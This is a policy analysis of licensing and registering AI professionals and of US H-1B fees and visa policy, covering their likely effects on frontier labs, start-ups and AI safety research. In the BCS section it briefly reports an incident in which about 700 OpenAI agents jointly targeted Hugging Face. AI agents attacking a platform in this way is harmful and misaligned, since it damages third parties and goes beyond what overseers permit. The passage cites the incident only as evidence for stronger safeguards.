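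NSPE now wants anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards of an engineering licence. If a state did this through its existing engineering law, the exemption would probably cover nearly everyone at a frontier lab. Texas may be able to avoid this problem, because its act lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain manufactured products when public safety is at stake. The same section treats software as a product, so the board could arguably require a seal on some AI systems without a new statute. The power covers only products that reach the public, so it probably would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use.

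### The British register

BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has about 70,000 members and keeps a public register of IT professionals. Registrants accept a code of conduct, and BCS can remove those who break it. Registration is voluntary, but BCS wants it to be compulsory for people whose work on AI has serious consequences. BCS president Alastair Revell said in its *Delivering on the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that chartered status, the institute's senior qualification, should become a licence to practise in fields such as AI. Removal from the register would then end a career in the field, as removal from the medical register does for a doctor.

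The institute's main evidence of public support is a poll it commissioned from YouGov, which questioned 2,202 adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the UK. According to BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), 85% wanted a compulsory public register, with an independent code of conduct, for IT professionals whose systems affect the public. The question compared this with the rules for doctors and lawyers. 82% wanted chartered or registered status to be compulsory for AI jobs with a high impact on people's lives.

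These are large majorities, so a politician who proposed a register would probably not face strong public opposition, but the poll can't show much more than that. Few people will oppose independent standards when the question compares them with medicine and mentions no drawbacks, such as higher costs or fewer engineers. Respondents also can't know whether registered engineers build safer systems, because nobody has measured it. Half of them thought a professional body such as BCS should be responsible for standards, which would benefit BCS, but 46% also chose the government and 41% a digital or AI regulator.

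BCS recommends less than its poll questions imply. It wants registration to be a condition of technology jobs in the public sector and at public-sector contractors, starting with senior staff. This would cover someone who builds a system to decide benefit claims, but a researcher at DeepMind only if her team worked on a government contract.

This gap became more obvious in September 2026, when Emma Logan, the institute's deputy president, made the case again at a conference in Edinburgh. She cited a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents together targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The incident supports her claim that developers need stronger safeguards, but the agents came from an American frontier lab, and a register for British public services would not have covered the people responsible for them.

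### A profession for people who check AI

The British government has so far chosen to professionalise AI assurance, the work of checking whether a system is safe, reliable and fit for its purpose. About 12,500 people in Britain already do this work. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, and that no organisation with national accreditation certifies the people who provide it. The government wrote that creating a regulated body immediately "may be premature". It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, and to consider certification or registration afterwards.

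Ministers launched a consortium to do this in June 2026 and put BCS in charge of it for an initial year. Its members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. People will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *One year on* reported that the code and the skills framework were still unfinished in September 2026.

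None of this requires AI developers to register, or companies to hire registered assessors. Cyber security offers a precedent, since a professional council in Britain is already building a register of cyber security practitioners. Clark (2025), then the minister for AI, told Parliament that the council's standards and register would help more people to enter the field, whereas a licence protects the public by keeping some people out.

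Assurance could still improve safety if assessors find faults that developers missed or chose not to disclose. Assessors' access to information may matter more than their qualifications, because even an excellent assessor can't say much about a model without seeing how the lab trained it. The UK government noted that companies often won't give assessors the information they need, sometimes for commercial reasons, and asked the consortium only to map these needs and prepare guidance.

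### What licensing does in other trades

*A Snapshot of Occupational Licensing in Texas*, by Timmons, Norris and Trudeau, estimates that about 21% of American workers hold a licence, compared with nearly a third according to Sharma. Much of the public argument about the effects of licensing comes from interested parties. *Licensing Should Not Be Bigger in Texas* (Bordelon, Ginn and colleagues, 2023), published by a free-market think tank, argues that licences reduce competition and inflate wages, often without improving the service.

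The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing, a lobby for the licensed professions whose members include NCEES and NSPE, paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to study technical fields such as engineering, architecture and accountancy. The alliance's *Testimony and Supporting Materials* (2022) reports that women in these fields earn 6.1% more on average after they gain a licence, and members of minorities 8.1% more. So both sides agree that licences raise pay. They disagree about whether the extra money rewards proven skill or comes from a shortage of competitors, which wage figures alone can't settle.

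Academic economists have made more progress by comparing the same job in states that regulate it differently. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, 2023) estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by about 15% and reduces the number of people working in it by about 29%. Customers seemed to value licensed work more, which made up for most of the higher price, but workers and customers together still lost about 12% of what the occupation was worth to them. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of state borders and found 17% to 27% fewer workers where a licence was compulsory.

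Licences can also make people less likely to move. In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (2020), Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner studied 22 licensed occupations and found that people whose occupation had a separate exam in each state moved between states about 7% less than other workers. They found no such effect for occupations with a national exam, which is a point in favour of the single federal board that Sharma now prefers.

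The evidence on quality is mixed. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website where Americans hire people for home repairs. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and colleagues used the different dates at which states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. The results may differ because many midwives at the time had little training and their mistakes could be fatal, while homeowners can usually tell when a repair has failed.

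A small company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals has something in common with those midwives, so a licence might help there, though it would also mean fewer developers and more expensive software.

These results carry over poorly to frontier labs. A lab that spends over a million dollars a year on an average employee could easily afford the exam fee and a month off for staff to study. The fall in numbers would probably be much smaller than 29% at the labs and larger at start-ups and universities, where money is tighter. This is a guess, since nobody has studied a licence in a field so small and so well paid. The studies also compare states within one country, so they wouldn't detect work moving abroad. A national licence could cause that in AI, because researchers can serve the same customers from another country, unlike plumbers. The studies also measure harm to customers or patients,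 while the worst dangers of frontier AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab.

### Titles, registers and licences

The Texas case shows that protecting a job title does little by itself. If a law reserved the title "AI engineer" for licence holders, labs would use titles such as "researcher" or "member of technical staff", as many already do, and nobody would have to change jobs.

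A voluntary register is worth joining only if employers or customers ask for it. In 1995 the Texas board invited its engineers to join a voluntary scheme for keeping their skills up to date, and about 10% did. Legislators made continuing education compulsory in 2003. A government that buys a lot of software could create demand for registration by hiring only registered suppliers, as BCS proposes. That would persuade many contractors to register, but it would give a researcher at a frontier lab no reason to leave or stay. Losing her registration would also do her little harm, since her employer never required it.

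Only a compulsory licence could force researchers out of their jobs or give them a reason to move abroad or into exempt research. To affect frontier labs, the law would have to cover company employees, whom American engineering law has mostly not covered. If it covered only those who approve a system, as in the Irish proposal for AI Architects, few researchers would have to qualify or have a reason to move.

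The British assurance plan might attract some researchers without forcing anyone to move. If banks, hospitals and ministries start requiring qualified assessors, people who understand how models fail will have more places to work outside the labs. Assurance firms will struggle to match the labs' pay, and the plan lists a shortage of skilled staff among the industry's problems.

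## The six-figure US fee on H-1B visas

Foreign researchers who want to work at an American lab need a visa, usually an H-1B. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1Bs. Courts have since stopped the government from collecting it, and officials have proposed a second fee that would cover more people. Both fees could change which employers can hire AI researchers from abroad, though neither was meant to affect AI safety.

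### How the H-1B works

The H-1B lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a job that requires at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. A worker usually gets three years and can extend to six. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. The median worker approved in fiscal year 2025 earned $133,000, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026).

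Employers want far more of these visas than the cap allows. They first register each candidate online, and the immigration service selects enough candidates to fill the cap. Employers may file a petition, the full application, only for candidates who are selected. For the 2026 fiscal year, employers submitted 343,981 registrations, about four for every place. The service used to select at random, so a lab that badly wanted a particular researcher could do little to improve its odds.

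Universities and their non-profit affiliates, non-profit research organisations and government research bodies are exempt from the cap and can hire at any time of year. Workers who have already been counted towards the cap can extend their stay or change jobs without being counted again. This is why only 106,711 of the 456,726 H-1B petitions in fiscal 2025 fell under the cap. But a researcher hired under a university's exemption has never been counted towards the cap, so a company that wants to recruit her must enter her in the lottery.

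### The proclamation and the courts

Trump's proclamation of 19 September 2025 barred new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employer paid $100,000. In it, he accused employers of using the visa to hold down salaries and alleged that some abuses threatened national security. At first the fee seemed to apply to every new petition, but guidance issued a month later limited it to people outside the country, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. Workers renewing an H-1B and foreign students switching to one after graduation didn't have to pay.

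Universities got no general exemption from this first fee (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*). A university recruiting a postdoctoral researcher from Zurich would therefore owe $100,000, often more than the researcher's annual salary, while a frontier lab hiring a Swiss student finishing a doctorate at Stanford would owe nothing.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued over the fee and lost in December 2025. Judge Beryl Howell in Washington held that the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners covered it. According to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel managers, she treated the economic effects of the H-1B as irrelevant to the case and left it to others to judge whether the policy was wise. An appeals court heard the case in March 2026. Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States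 of Ameri, et al* reported that two of the judges seemed uneasy about the government's claim that courts could not review the fee at all.

The challengers gained a better argument in February, when the Supreme Court overturned Trump's global tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The Chamber's lawyer wrote to the appeals court that the visa fee was plainly a tax too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026). On 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, a judge in Massachusetts, ruled for 20 states that had sued separately, finding that the fee was an unlawful tax that Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026).

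The fee did not end at once, because Sorokin partly paused his own ruling on 12 June so that the government could ask a higher court for a longer delay (the law firm Fredrikson, 2026). The appeals court in Boston refused the longer delay on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges on that panel, so their refusal is a poor guide to what the Supreme Court might do.

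Trump extended the proclamation for another year anyway, on 18 September 2026. Twelve days later, the judge in a third case issued a preliminary injunction because the government had not followed the proper rulemaking procedure. The Department of Homeland Security then suspended the fee while the litigation continues, though the proclamation formally remains in force. AIP reported on 23 November that the fee was still suspended.

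### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August 2026, after losing in Massachusetts, the government proposed a replacement that would add $103,265 to the cost of every petition under the cap. The proposal relies on the department's ordinary authority to charge for immigration services instead of the president's power over entry.

The new fee would fall on different employers than the first. Universities and public and non-profit research organisations would be exempt because they are outside the cap. But companies would pay for people already in the United States, including the Stanford graduate who was exempt from the first fee. Extensions and most job changes would remain exempt. If courts revived the first fee, a company hiring from abroad would owe both, a total of $203,265 per person.

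Officials calculated the fee by dividing about $8.78 billion in costs at six agencies by 85,000 visas. The immigration service would receive about a third of the money. Almost as much would go to the immigration courts, which handle deportation cases, and some would pay for refugees' medical examinations and travel. The Department of Homeland Security argues that the law lets it recover the "full costs" of the immigration system from whichever applicants can best afford them, though it accepts that it has never used the power on this scale.

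The proposed fee looks vulnerable to the objection that defeated the first one. A judge may well call the charge a tax if an employer pays over $100,000, mostly to fund services it will never use. RN Law Group's *DHS Proposes a $103,265 Fee on Every H-1B Cap Petition* (2026), an analysis by immigration lawyers, predicts lawsuits within days of a final rule.

The public could comment until 24 September, and the fee was still a proposal in late November. It would first apply to visas for the 2028 fiscal year, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Registration for those would normally open in March 2027, so companies may have to choose candidates before they know what a visa will cost.

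### A lottery weighted by pay

The government has also replaced the random visa lottery with a weighted one. The rule was published on 29 December 2025 and is already in effect, starting with the selection for fiscal 2027. The Department of Labor sets four wage levels for each occupation, and candidates now get from one entry for a job offer at the lowest level to four for one at the highest, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*. Someone at the top level has slightly less than four times the chance of someone at the bottom, because nobody can win twice.

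The weighting favours experienced workers and employers who pay more than the usual rate for the job. Forum Together, an immigration advocacy group, expects entry-level workers, recent graduates and smaller employers to lose out. Because wage levels are specific to each occupation, a senior person in a modestly paid field can get more entries than a junior programmer who earns more.

Frontier labs should do very well under this system. They pay so far above the normal range for computing jobs that most of their candidates, including some new PhDs, probably qualify for four entries. A start-up that pays a modest salary and makes up the difference in shares may get only one or two entries for an equally good researcher, because the levels are based on wages.

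### What the fee would cost different employers

If an employer pays $100,000 for a three-year visa, the fee comes to about $33,300 a year, which adds 22% to a $150,000 salary but only 3% to a $1 million pay package. The annual cost also depends on how long the worker stays.

| Annual pay | Leaves after one year | Stays three years | Stays six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $133,000 (H-1B median) | 75% | 25% | 13% |
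| $150,000 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| $1 million | 10% | 3% | 2% |

*The $100,000 fee as a share of the worker's total pay over the period.*

These fees are small for a frontier lab. If Anthropic hired 100 people a year under the proposed rule, the fees would come to $10.3 million, or under 0.2% of what it spends on personnel. The fee might even help the labs. If it deters other companies from competing for visas, a lab's candidates become more likely to get one, and for a researcher the lab really wants, better odds could easily be worth $100,000. Labs can also try another visa, such as the O-1A for people of extraordinary ability, or employ the person in London.

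A start-up that has raised $3 million and wants to hire three foreign engineers would owe $309,795, about a tenth of its money, before any of them started work. It would have to pay the fee in cash, although it may pay much of its engineers' compensation in shares. An immigration lawyer quoted by McKenzie noted that the proposal offers no refund if the government rejects the petition, and warned that a company could pay the fee and then lose the employee to another firm.

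This second risk would be a particular problem in AI. Because the fee would not apply to someone who has already counted towards the cap, a frontier lab could wait for a start-up to bring a researcher in, then hire that researcher without paying it. Start-ups would in effect be paying part of the labs' recruitment costs. Not all start-ups would struggle to do so. Those founded by famous researchers and holding a billion dollars are closer to frontier labs than to a three-engineer company in their ability to pay the fee.

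The Department of Homeland Security estimated that the fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 (76%) of the 14,541 small employers it identified among those that filed petitions under the cap in fiscal 2025. It defined "significant" as more than 1% of annual revenue, a fairly low bar that includes any small employer with revenue below about $10.3 million. However, the calculation is based on only one petition per employer, and many AI start-ups have hardly any revenue. Officials considered an exemption or discount for small employers but rejected it because it would give companies a strong incentive to avoid the fee, presumably by hiring through small employers.

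Universities would do better under the proposal than under the proclamation, and they would gain a modest advantage over companies. They could recruit from any country without the fee or the lottery, while a company that wanted to hire one of their foreign researchers on an H-1B would face both. The fee could be enough to stop a start-up from making the hire. The lottery is a much bigger obstacle than the money for a frontier lab, as it was before either fee existed.

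The proposal would also make it more expensive for companies to keep foreign graduates of American universities. These graduates can work for up to three years on an extension of their student visa, called Optional Practical Training, while an employer decides whether to sponsor them. The government sent a proposal for fees on this scheme to the White House for review in August 2026, and reports put the amount at around $100,000. If both this fee and the H-1B fee took effect, a company could have to pay for a graduate's training period before it knew whether the graduate was worth sponsoring for an H-1B.

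### What has happened to hiring

The best evidence comes from the months when employers had to pay the first fee. H-1B petitions going through American consulates, which are mostly for people abroad, were 91% lower from September 2025 to May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Forum Together attributes the figure to government statistics. Employers still filed enough petitions to reach the cap for fiscal 2027.

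The most likely explanation is that employers switched to candidates who were already in the United States, whom they could hire without paying the fee. If so, the first fee changed who got the visas much more than how many people got them. In AI, this would have helped foreign students at American universities and hurt researchers trained abroad. But the figures don't separate AI researchers from everyone else. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) notes that the heaviest users of the H-1B have been technology companies and IT services firms. Most of their staff do ordinary software work.

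The experience is a poor guide to the effects of the proposed fee, because companies could no longer avoid paying by hiring from an American campus. They would have to pay, leave the job empty, use another visa, hire an American or move the work abroad.

Forum Together warns that employers may move operations to other countries, but does not say how many have done so. Canada is planning a faster route for H-1B holders, one of several national schemes to recruit foreign researchers. A report by the American Institute of Physics, described by McKenzie, suggested that worries about science funding and changes to visa policy drove a record departure of foreign physics PhDs from the United States in 2025. It is hard to say how much the fee contributed, and physicists may not be typical of AI researchers, who can earn more in the United States.

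The net flow of AI researchers into the United States has been falling since 2022, but the proclamation imposing the fee came only in September 2025, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

### Borjas's estimates and the Cato reply

The government's main argument is that employers use the H-1B to get cheaper workers. It relies on a 2026 paper by the economist George Borjas, which found that H-1B workers earned 16.1% less than Americans of the same age, sex, education, occupation and area. Borjas then simulated demand for the visas and concluded that employers would be willing to pay a one-time fee of $100,000 to $200,000. By these estimates, a fee of $103,265 would offset some of the employer's savings and still leave enough demand to fill the cap.

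For a worker on the median $133,000, a gap of 16.1% means that a comparable American would earn about $158,500. The employer saves about $25,500 a year, which adds up to more than the fee over six years ($153,000) but not over three ($76,500). The company would have to keep the worker for about four years to break even on wages alone, and H-1B workers are free to change jobs. The true gap could also be smaller. Borjas's visa data run from 2021 to 2024 and his figures for Americans come from 2023, so the estimate depends on how well he allowed for wage growth. It also depends on how similar the two groups are in ways the data don't record.

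*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposing view. It presents the renewed fee as one of several measures that restrict businesses from hiring skilled foreigners. Stuart Anderson, who runs a research group on immigration and trade, has also questioned the government's forecast that employers would pay for 85,000 visas a year. He noted that applications fell sharply after the first fee, and suggested that the real aim is to end employers' use of the H-1B.

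Anderson's evidence against Borjas is weaker than it seems. Employers could avoid the first fee by hiring people already in the country, so those who refused to pay it might still pay a fee they couldn't avoid. But the government's evidence is no better. Apart from Borjas's simulation, it relies on how employers responded to earlier increases, including a $600 charge added in 2024 to help fund the asylum system. Those responses are very weak evidence of how employers would respond to an increase of more than $100,000.

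The government also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It forecasts that employers will pay for every available visa, but it counts as a benefit that they will hire fewer foreigners when a qualified American is available. RN Law Group considers this a contradiction that could lead a court to strike down the rule. Both claims could be true if the fee pushed out employers looking for cheap labour and other employers took their places. But the number of H-1B workers would then stay the same, and it isn't obvious how American workers as a group would benefit.

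A better argument for a fee is that a random lottery is a bad way to allocate 85,000 scarce visas, and a fee would direct them to the employers who value them most. But the weighted lottery already does some of this without charging anybody, and a fee favours employers with cash over those with good ideas. In any case, frontier labs don't recruit abroad to save 16% on wages, so underpayment is not much of a problem there.

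### Effects on AI safety

There seems to be no study of how the fee affects AI safety, so any answer has to be inferred from pay, visa rules and the filing figures.

The proposed fee would probably concentrate researchers in frontier labs. It costs the labs little and start-ups a lot, and the weighted lottery also favors the labs. People who think a few large labs are easier to supervise than many small ones might see this as a benefit. The effect is likely to be small, because both policies apply only to new entrants, and the labs also hire Americans, permanent residents and people who already have a visa.

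The fee probably would not slow frontier research. As long as the cap fills, the same number of people arrive, and more of them may go to the companies that train the most capable models. The weighted lottery alone could therefore speed up those companies' work a little. A researcher who can't get a visa may still do frontier research at DeepMind's headquarters in London, or work for a lab in another country that the US government cannot regulate. Sending people elsewhere makes AI safer only if they do less dangerous work there or are better supervised, and the fee makes neither more likely.

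The exemption for non-profit research organisations could help evaluation groups such as METR, which could probably qualify and recruit from abroad without the fee or the lottery. These groups can't match the labs' pay, so saving $100,000 matters much more to them. Labs would also find it harder to hire away their foreign staff, because a lab would have to win each of them a place under the cap. This benefit is an accident of how Congress wrote the cap, but it would make the proposal better for safety research outside the labs than the proclamation was.

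A less conspicuous proposal, which the department sent to the White House in August 2026, could matter more. It would abolish the grace period that gives H-1B workers who lose their jobs up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. Suppose Dana, the engineer who wanted three more weeks of testing, held an H-1B. If she refused to approve the launch and her manager dismissed her, she might have to leave the United States almost immediately, even if other labs wanted to hire her. Foreign researchers would therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet about risks unless they had already arranged another job.

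## Visas and grants meant to attract AI researchers

The Biden administration tried to make it easier to bring foreign AI researchers into the United States, two years before Trump's fee made it more expensive. Only Congress can create a new kind of visa, so officials tried to bring in more researchers on existing ones. *Meeting US Defense Science and Engineering Workforce Needs* (Nice, 2024) describes how these visas work, and three of them matter most here.

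- The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science and business. It has no annual cap and no maximum stay, but an employer or agent has to file the petition.
- The EB-1A gives permanent residence (a green card) to people who meet a similar standard.
- The national interest waiver gives a green card to people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability whose work benefits the country. They can petition for themselves, without a job offer.

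Both green-card routes have annual limits, including a limit for each country of origin. These limits restrict applicants from India and China the most, so a researcher from either country may be approved and still wait years for the card.

### Biden's order and memorandum

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its immigration provisions (Federal Register, 2023) appear under innovation and competition, not safety. They required officials to speed up visa appointments for AI experts, publish a guide to their options, look for talent abroad, and clarify who qualifies for the O-1A and the two green-card routes. Officials only had to "consider" several more ambitious changes, such as letting more people renew a visa without leaving the country. Two immigration lawyers, Mehta and Box (2023), asked in *Will the Immigration Provisions in the AI Executive Order Bring Meaningful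 Change* whether the provisions were window dressing.

A year later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) called admitting people highly skilled in AI "a national security priority". Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every legal power they had to bring such people in quickly. He also asked officials to explore narrowing the criteria for a security check that, as AIP explained, involves several agencies and can delay a visa.

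The results were modest. The Institute for Progress' *Selected Biden Administration actions by departments and agencies* lists what officials did. The most important step came in January 2022, well before the order, when the immigration service (USCIS) published its first written guidance on how people with science and engineering doctorates could qualify for the O-1A and the waiver. Much of the rest took effect in the last six weeks of Biden's presidency. In December 2024, the State Department removed 35 countries, including India and China, from a list that requires many exchange visitors to go home for two years after their stay. A rule on the H-1B, in force from 17 January 2025, clarified which research organisations are exempt from the cap. USCIS also added examples from critical and emerging technologies to its O-1 guidance, according to the law firm BAL's *O-1 visa policy manual guidance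 updates issued* (2025). The Labor Department asked for public comments on its list of occupations short of American workers but never finished updating it. An update could have spared many AI employers a slow labour-market test.

### Did more researchers come?

The number of AI researchers these measures brought in is unknown because the published figures cover all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The figures also end in September 2023, a month before the order, so they can be used to evaluate only the 2022 guidance.

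Most of the increase in O-1A approvals in STEM in fiscal 2022 probably had a cause other than the guidance, such as the end of pandemic restrictions. According to USCIS's *STEM-Related Petition Trends*, these approvals rose by 29%, from 3,550 in fiscal 2021 to 4,570 in fiscal 2022, but approvals outside STEM also rose by 21%. If STEM approvals had grown only at that rate, there would have been about 260 fewer. In 2023 the number stayed flat at 4,560. (A heading in the same document gives a 33% rise that year, but the document's own table contradicts it.) The largest jump in the series, 54%, came in fiscal 2019 under Trump, without any new guidance.

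Use of the waiver grew much faster, with STEM approvals rising from 7,670 in fiscal 2021 to 21,240 in fiscal 2023. However, petitions from outside STEM grew faster still, and the number of STEM workers sponsored by employers through the ordinary version of the same green card fell by about 15,000 in 2023. Many of the new waiver applicants would probably have applied for a green card anyway and chose the waiver because it was a better route.

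That change may still matter for safety, because a researcher who petitions for herself doesn't need her employer's goodwill to stay in the country. Dana, the engineer who might have to leave within days of refusing to approve a launch, would be much harder to intimidate if she had a green card.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to look for actions taken under the order that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association. The revocation did not automatically cancel guidance that agencies had already issued. USCIS's *Revising Guidance for Pertinent Visa Categories* (2025), an alert from August, still cited the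 waiver guidance published in Biden's last week in office.

The national security memorandum lasted longer. LawAI, a research group on AI law, was unsure whether Trump would accept the memorandum's immigration provisions. In June 2026 he rescinded the whole document, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called outdated and burdensome. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to hire more AI specialists but has nothing on visas.

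How officers decide cases has probably mattered more than either document. Approval rates for the EB-1A fell from 75% near the end of Biden's term to 32% by mid-2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026). Lawyers blame tougher scrutiny, but the reasons remain uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026). Since August 2026, officers have also been freer to refuse a petition without first asking for missing evidence, as the University of Washington warned its foreign students in *USCIS revises policy on RFEs and NOIDs* (2026).

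The waiver's approval rate began falling under Biden, while petitions were surging, so Trump isn't responsible for all of the decline. Weaker candidates may have applied once the route became popular. The rate was about 80% in fiscal 2023, 71% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, according to figures in the National Law Review. It was 42.6% in the last three months of 2025, according to *USCIS Releases First Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026).

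In the same three months, USCIS approved 91% of O-1 petitions, a figure that includes artists as well as scientists. A frontier lab can therefore still expect to get a temporary visa for a well-known researcher from abroad. She will find it harder to become a permanent resident, because the United States has narrowed the routes that researchers control themselves. Until she becomes one, her right to stay will depend on an employer or agent.

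### Offers from other governments

Several other governments announced recruitment schemes in 2025, when American scientists were worried about research funding and visas. These schemes all cover science in general, and AI is at most one of several priorities.

Britain already had the Global Talent visa, which lets recognised or promising leaders in research and digital technology move there without a job offer, usually after an expert body has endorsed them. In June 2025, ministers added a £54 million Global Talent Fund that pays selected universities and institutes to bring in 60 to 80 people, including members of the lead researchers' teams. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person over five years. The money covers both relocation and research, and the annual amount per person is far below what Anthropic spends on an average employee.

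The European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. Under the program, winners of the EU's most prestigious research grants can get an extra €2 million for moving to Europe, double the previous amount. Canada's November 2025 budget set aside about C$1.7 billion over more than a decade to recruit over 1,000 researchers from abroad. Most of the money pays for university chairs and laboratories.

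China's K visa, which began on 1 October 2025, is for young people who have at least a bachelor's degree in science or technology from a recognised university, or who teach or do research at one. They don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, and the visa comes with no money. China published the rules in August, a month before Trump announced the H-1B fee, though commentators often described the visa as a response to the fee.

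None of these governments seems to have published a count of the AI researchers it attracted. The British and Canadian targets are so small that meeting them in full would barely affect national statistics, though 20 excellent people could change a university department.

Visas and grants also tend to lead researchers to different kinds of employers. Someone with a Global Talent visa can work at DeepMind or at a university, and DeepMind pays more. The grants go mostly to universities and public institutes, so they could draw some researchers out of industry, or at least give academics a reason not to enter it.

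### Who stayed and who stopped coming

The best evidence on whether foreign researchers stay concerns Chinese researchers in the United States. Researchers at the Paulson Institute randomly chose 175 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced their 675 authors. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

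With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. The study also classifies institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone who moved to an American company's office in another country could count as having stayed. But the result fits an earlier finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that 91% of Chinese students who finished an AI doctorate in the United States were still there five years later. Those data run only through 2018, before most of the recent tension between the two countries.

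The ten who went to Chinese institutions include Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Another founded a start-up, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors. A stay rate counts Yang and a junior co-author equally, so it can be high even when the losses are serious.

The figures for new arrivals are worse. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors who had studied in China as undergraduates worked at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang give no equivalent figure for the 2022 conference, but we can estimate one. American institutions employed 42% of the authors sampled that year, and 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying the two suggests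 that Chinese graduates at American institutions made up about 16% of all authors. Since nearly half of all authors were of Chinese origin, only about a third of them worked for American institutions.

The same calculation for 2019 also gives about 16% of all authors. American institutions therefore seem to have kept their share of the world's top researchers who came from China, while China kept nearly all of the growth. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different reports. It also can't separate the effect of American visa policy from that of improving Chinese universities and companies, where ambitious researchers who had to go abroad for frontier work ten years ago may now prefer to stay.

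High stay rates are also compatible with the collapse in net movement into the United States that Stanford HAI found after 2022, because net movement can fall almost to zero when fewer people arrive, even if hardly anyone leaves. *Brain Freeze* (2026) found that universities are the main way the United States recruits and keeps foreign STEM workers. It also reports survey evidence that proposed restrictions would deter many students from coming or staying. Most famous researchers first arrived as unknown students, so a policy aimed at people who are already famous does little about this.

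### Whether admission makes AI safer

Biden's memorandum makes the clearest official argument that attracting researchers helps safety. It says that American leadership lets like-minded countries work together to reduce accidents and misuse and to prioritise vital research, and that the country's lead depends partly on foreign talent. Nice described a related argument from the national security community, which worries about competition with China and about staffing defence research. This is mainly a case for American power, with safety as one of the benefits.

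The arguments against admitting AI researchers are more scattered. The Center for Immigration Studies' *President Biden Directs Agencies to Fast Track Immigrant Visas* attacked the memorandum on labour-market grounds, arguing that shortages shouldn't exist if employers are free to pay more. That argument has little to do with safety. The security worry appears in The Washington Times (2025), which reported on a survey of leaders at Chinese state-backed AI institutions, several of whom had trained or worked at American universities and companies. People who want AI development to slow down have a reason to oppose visas that supply frontier labs with staff, but they have mostly campaigned about models and compute.

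It helps to take the arguments for admission separately, because they depend on different facts.

Admitting AI researchers brings in some who work on safety, but it doesn't necessarily raise safety's share of the field. If a country admits 100 researchers and five work on safety, in a field where 5% already do, safety research grows in the same proportion as everything else. Admission helps only if the newcomers are more interested in safety than the researchers already there, if safety research benefits more than other AI research from being near the best models, or if more safety research in absolute terms is valuable even when capabilities also advance faster. The second condition is plausible, since some kinds of safety research require access to a lab's models, which outsiders lack. Nobody seems to have measured whether newcomers are more interested in safety.

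The argument that admitting researchers moves them to countries with better oversight holds only if the destination has better oversight than the place they left. That is doubtful for someone who moves from London or Toronto to San Francisco. The argument has become weaker since Biden made it, because Trump revoked the order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and rescinded the memorandum that set up voluntary government testing. Some states have since passed their own AI laws, so the United States still has some rules, but supporters of the argument should know what those rules are before using them to justify admitting people.

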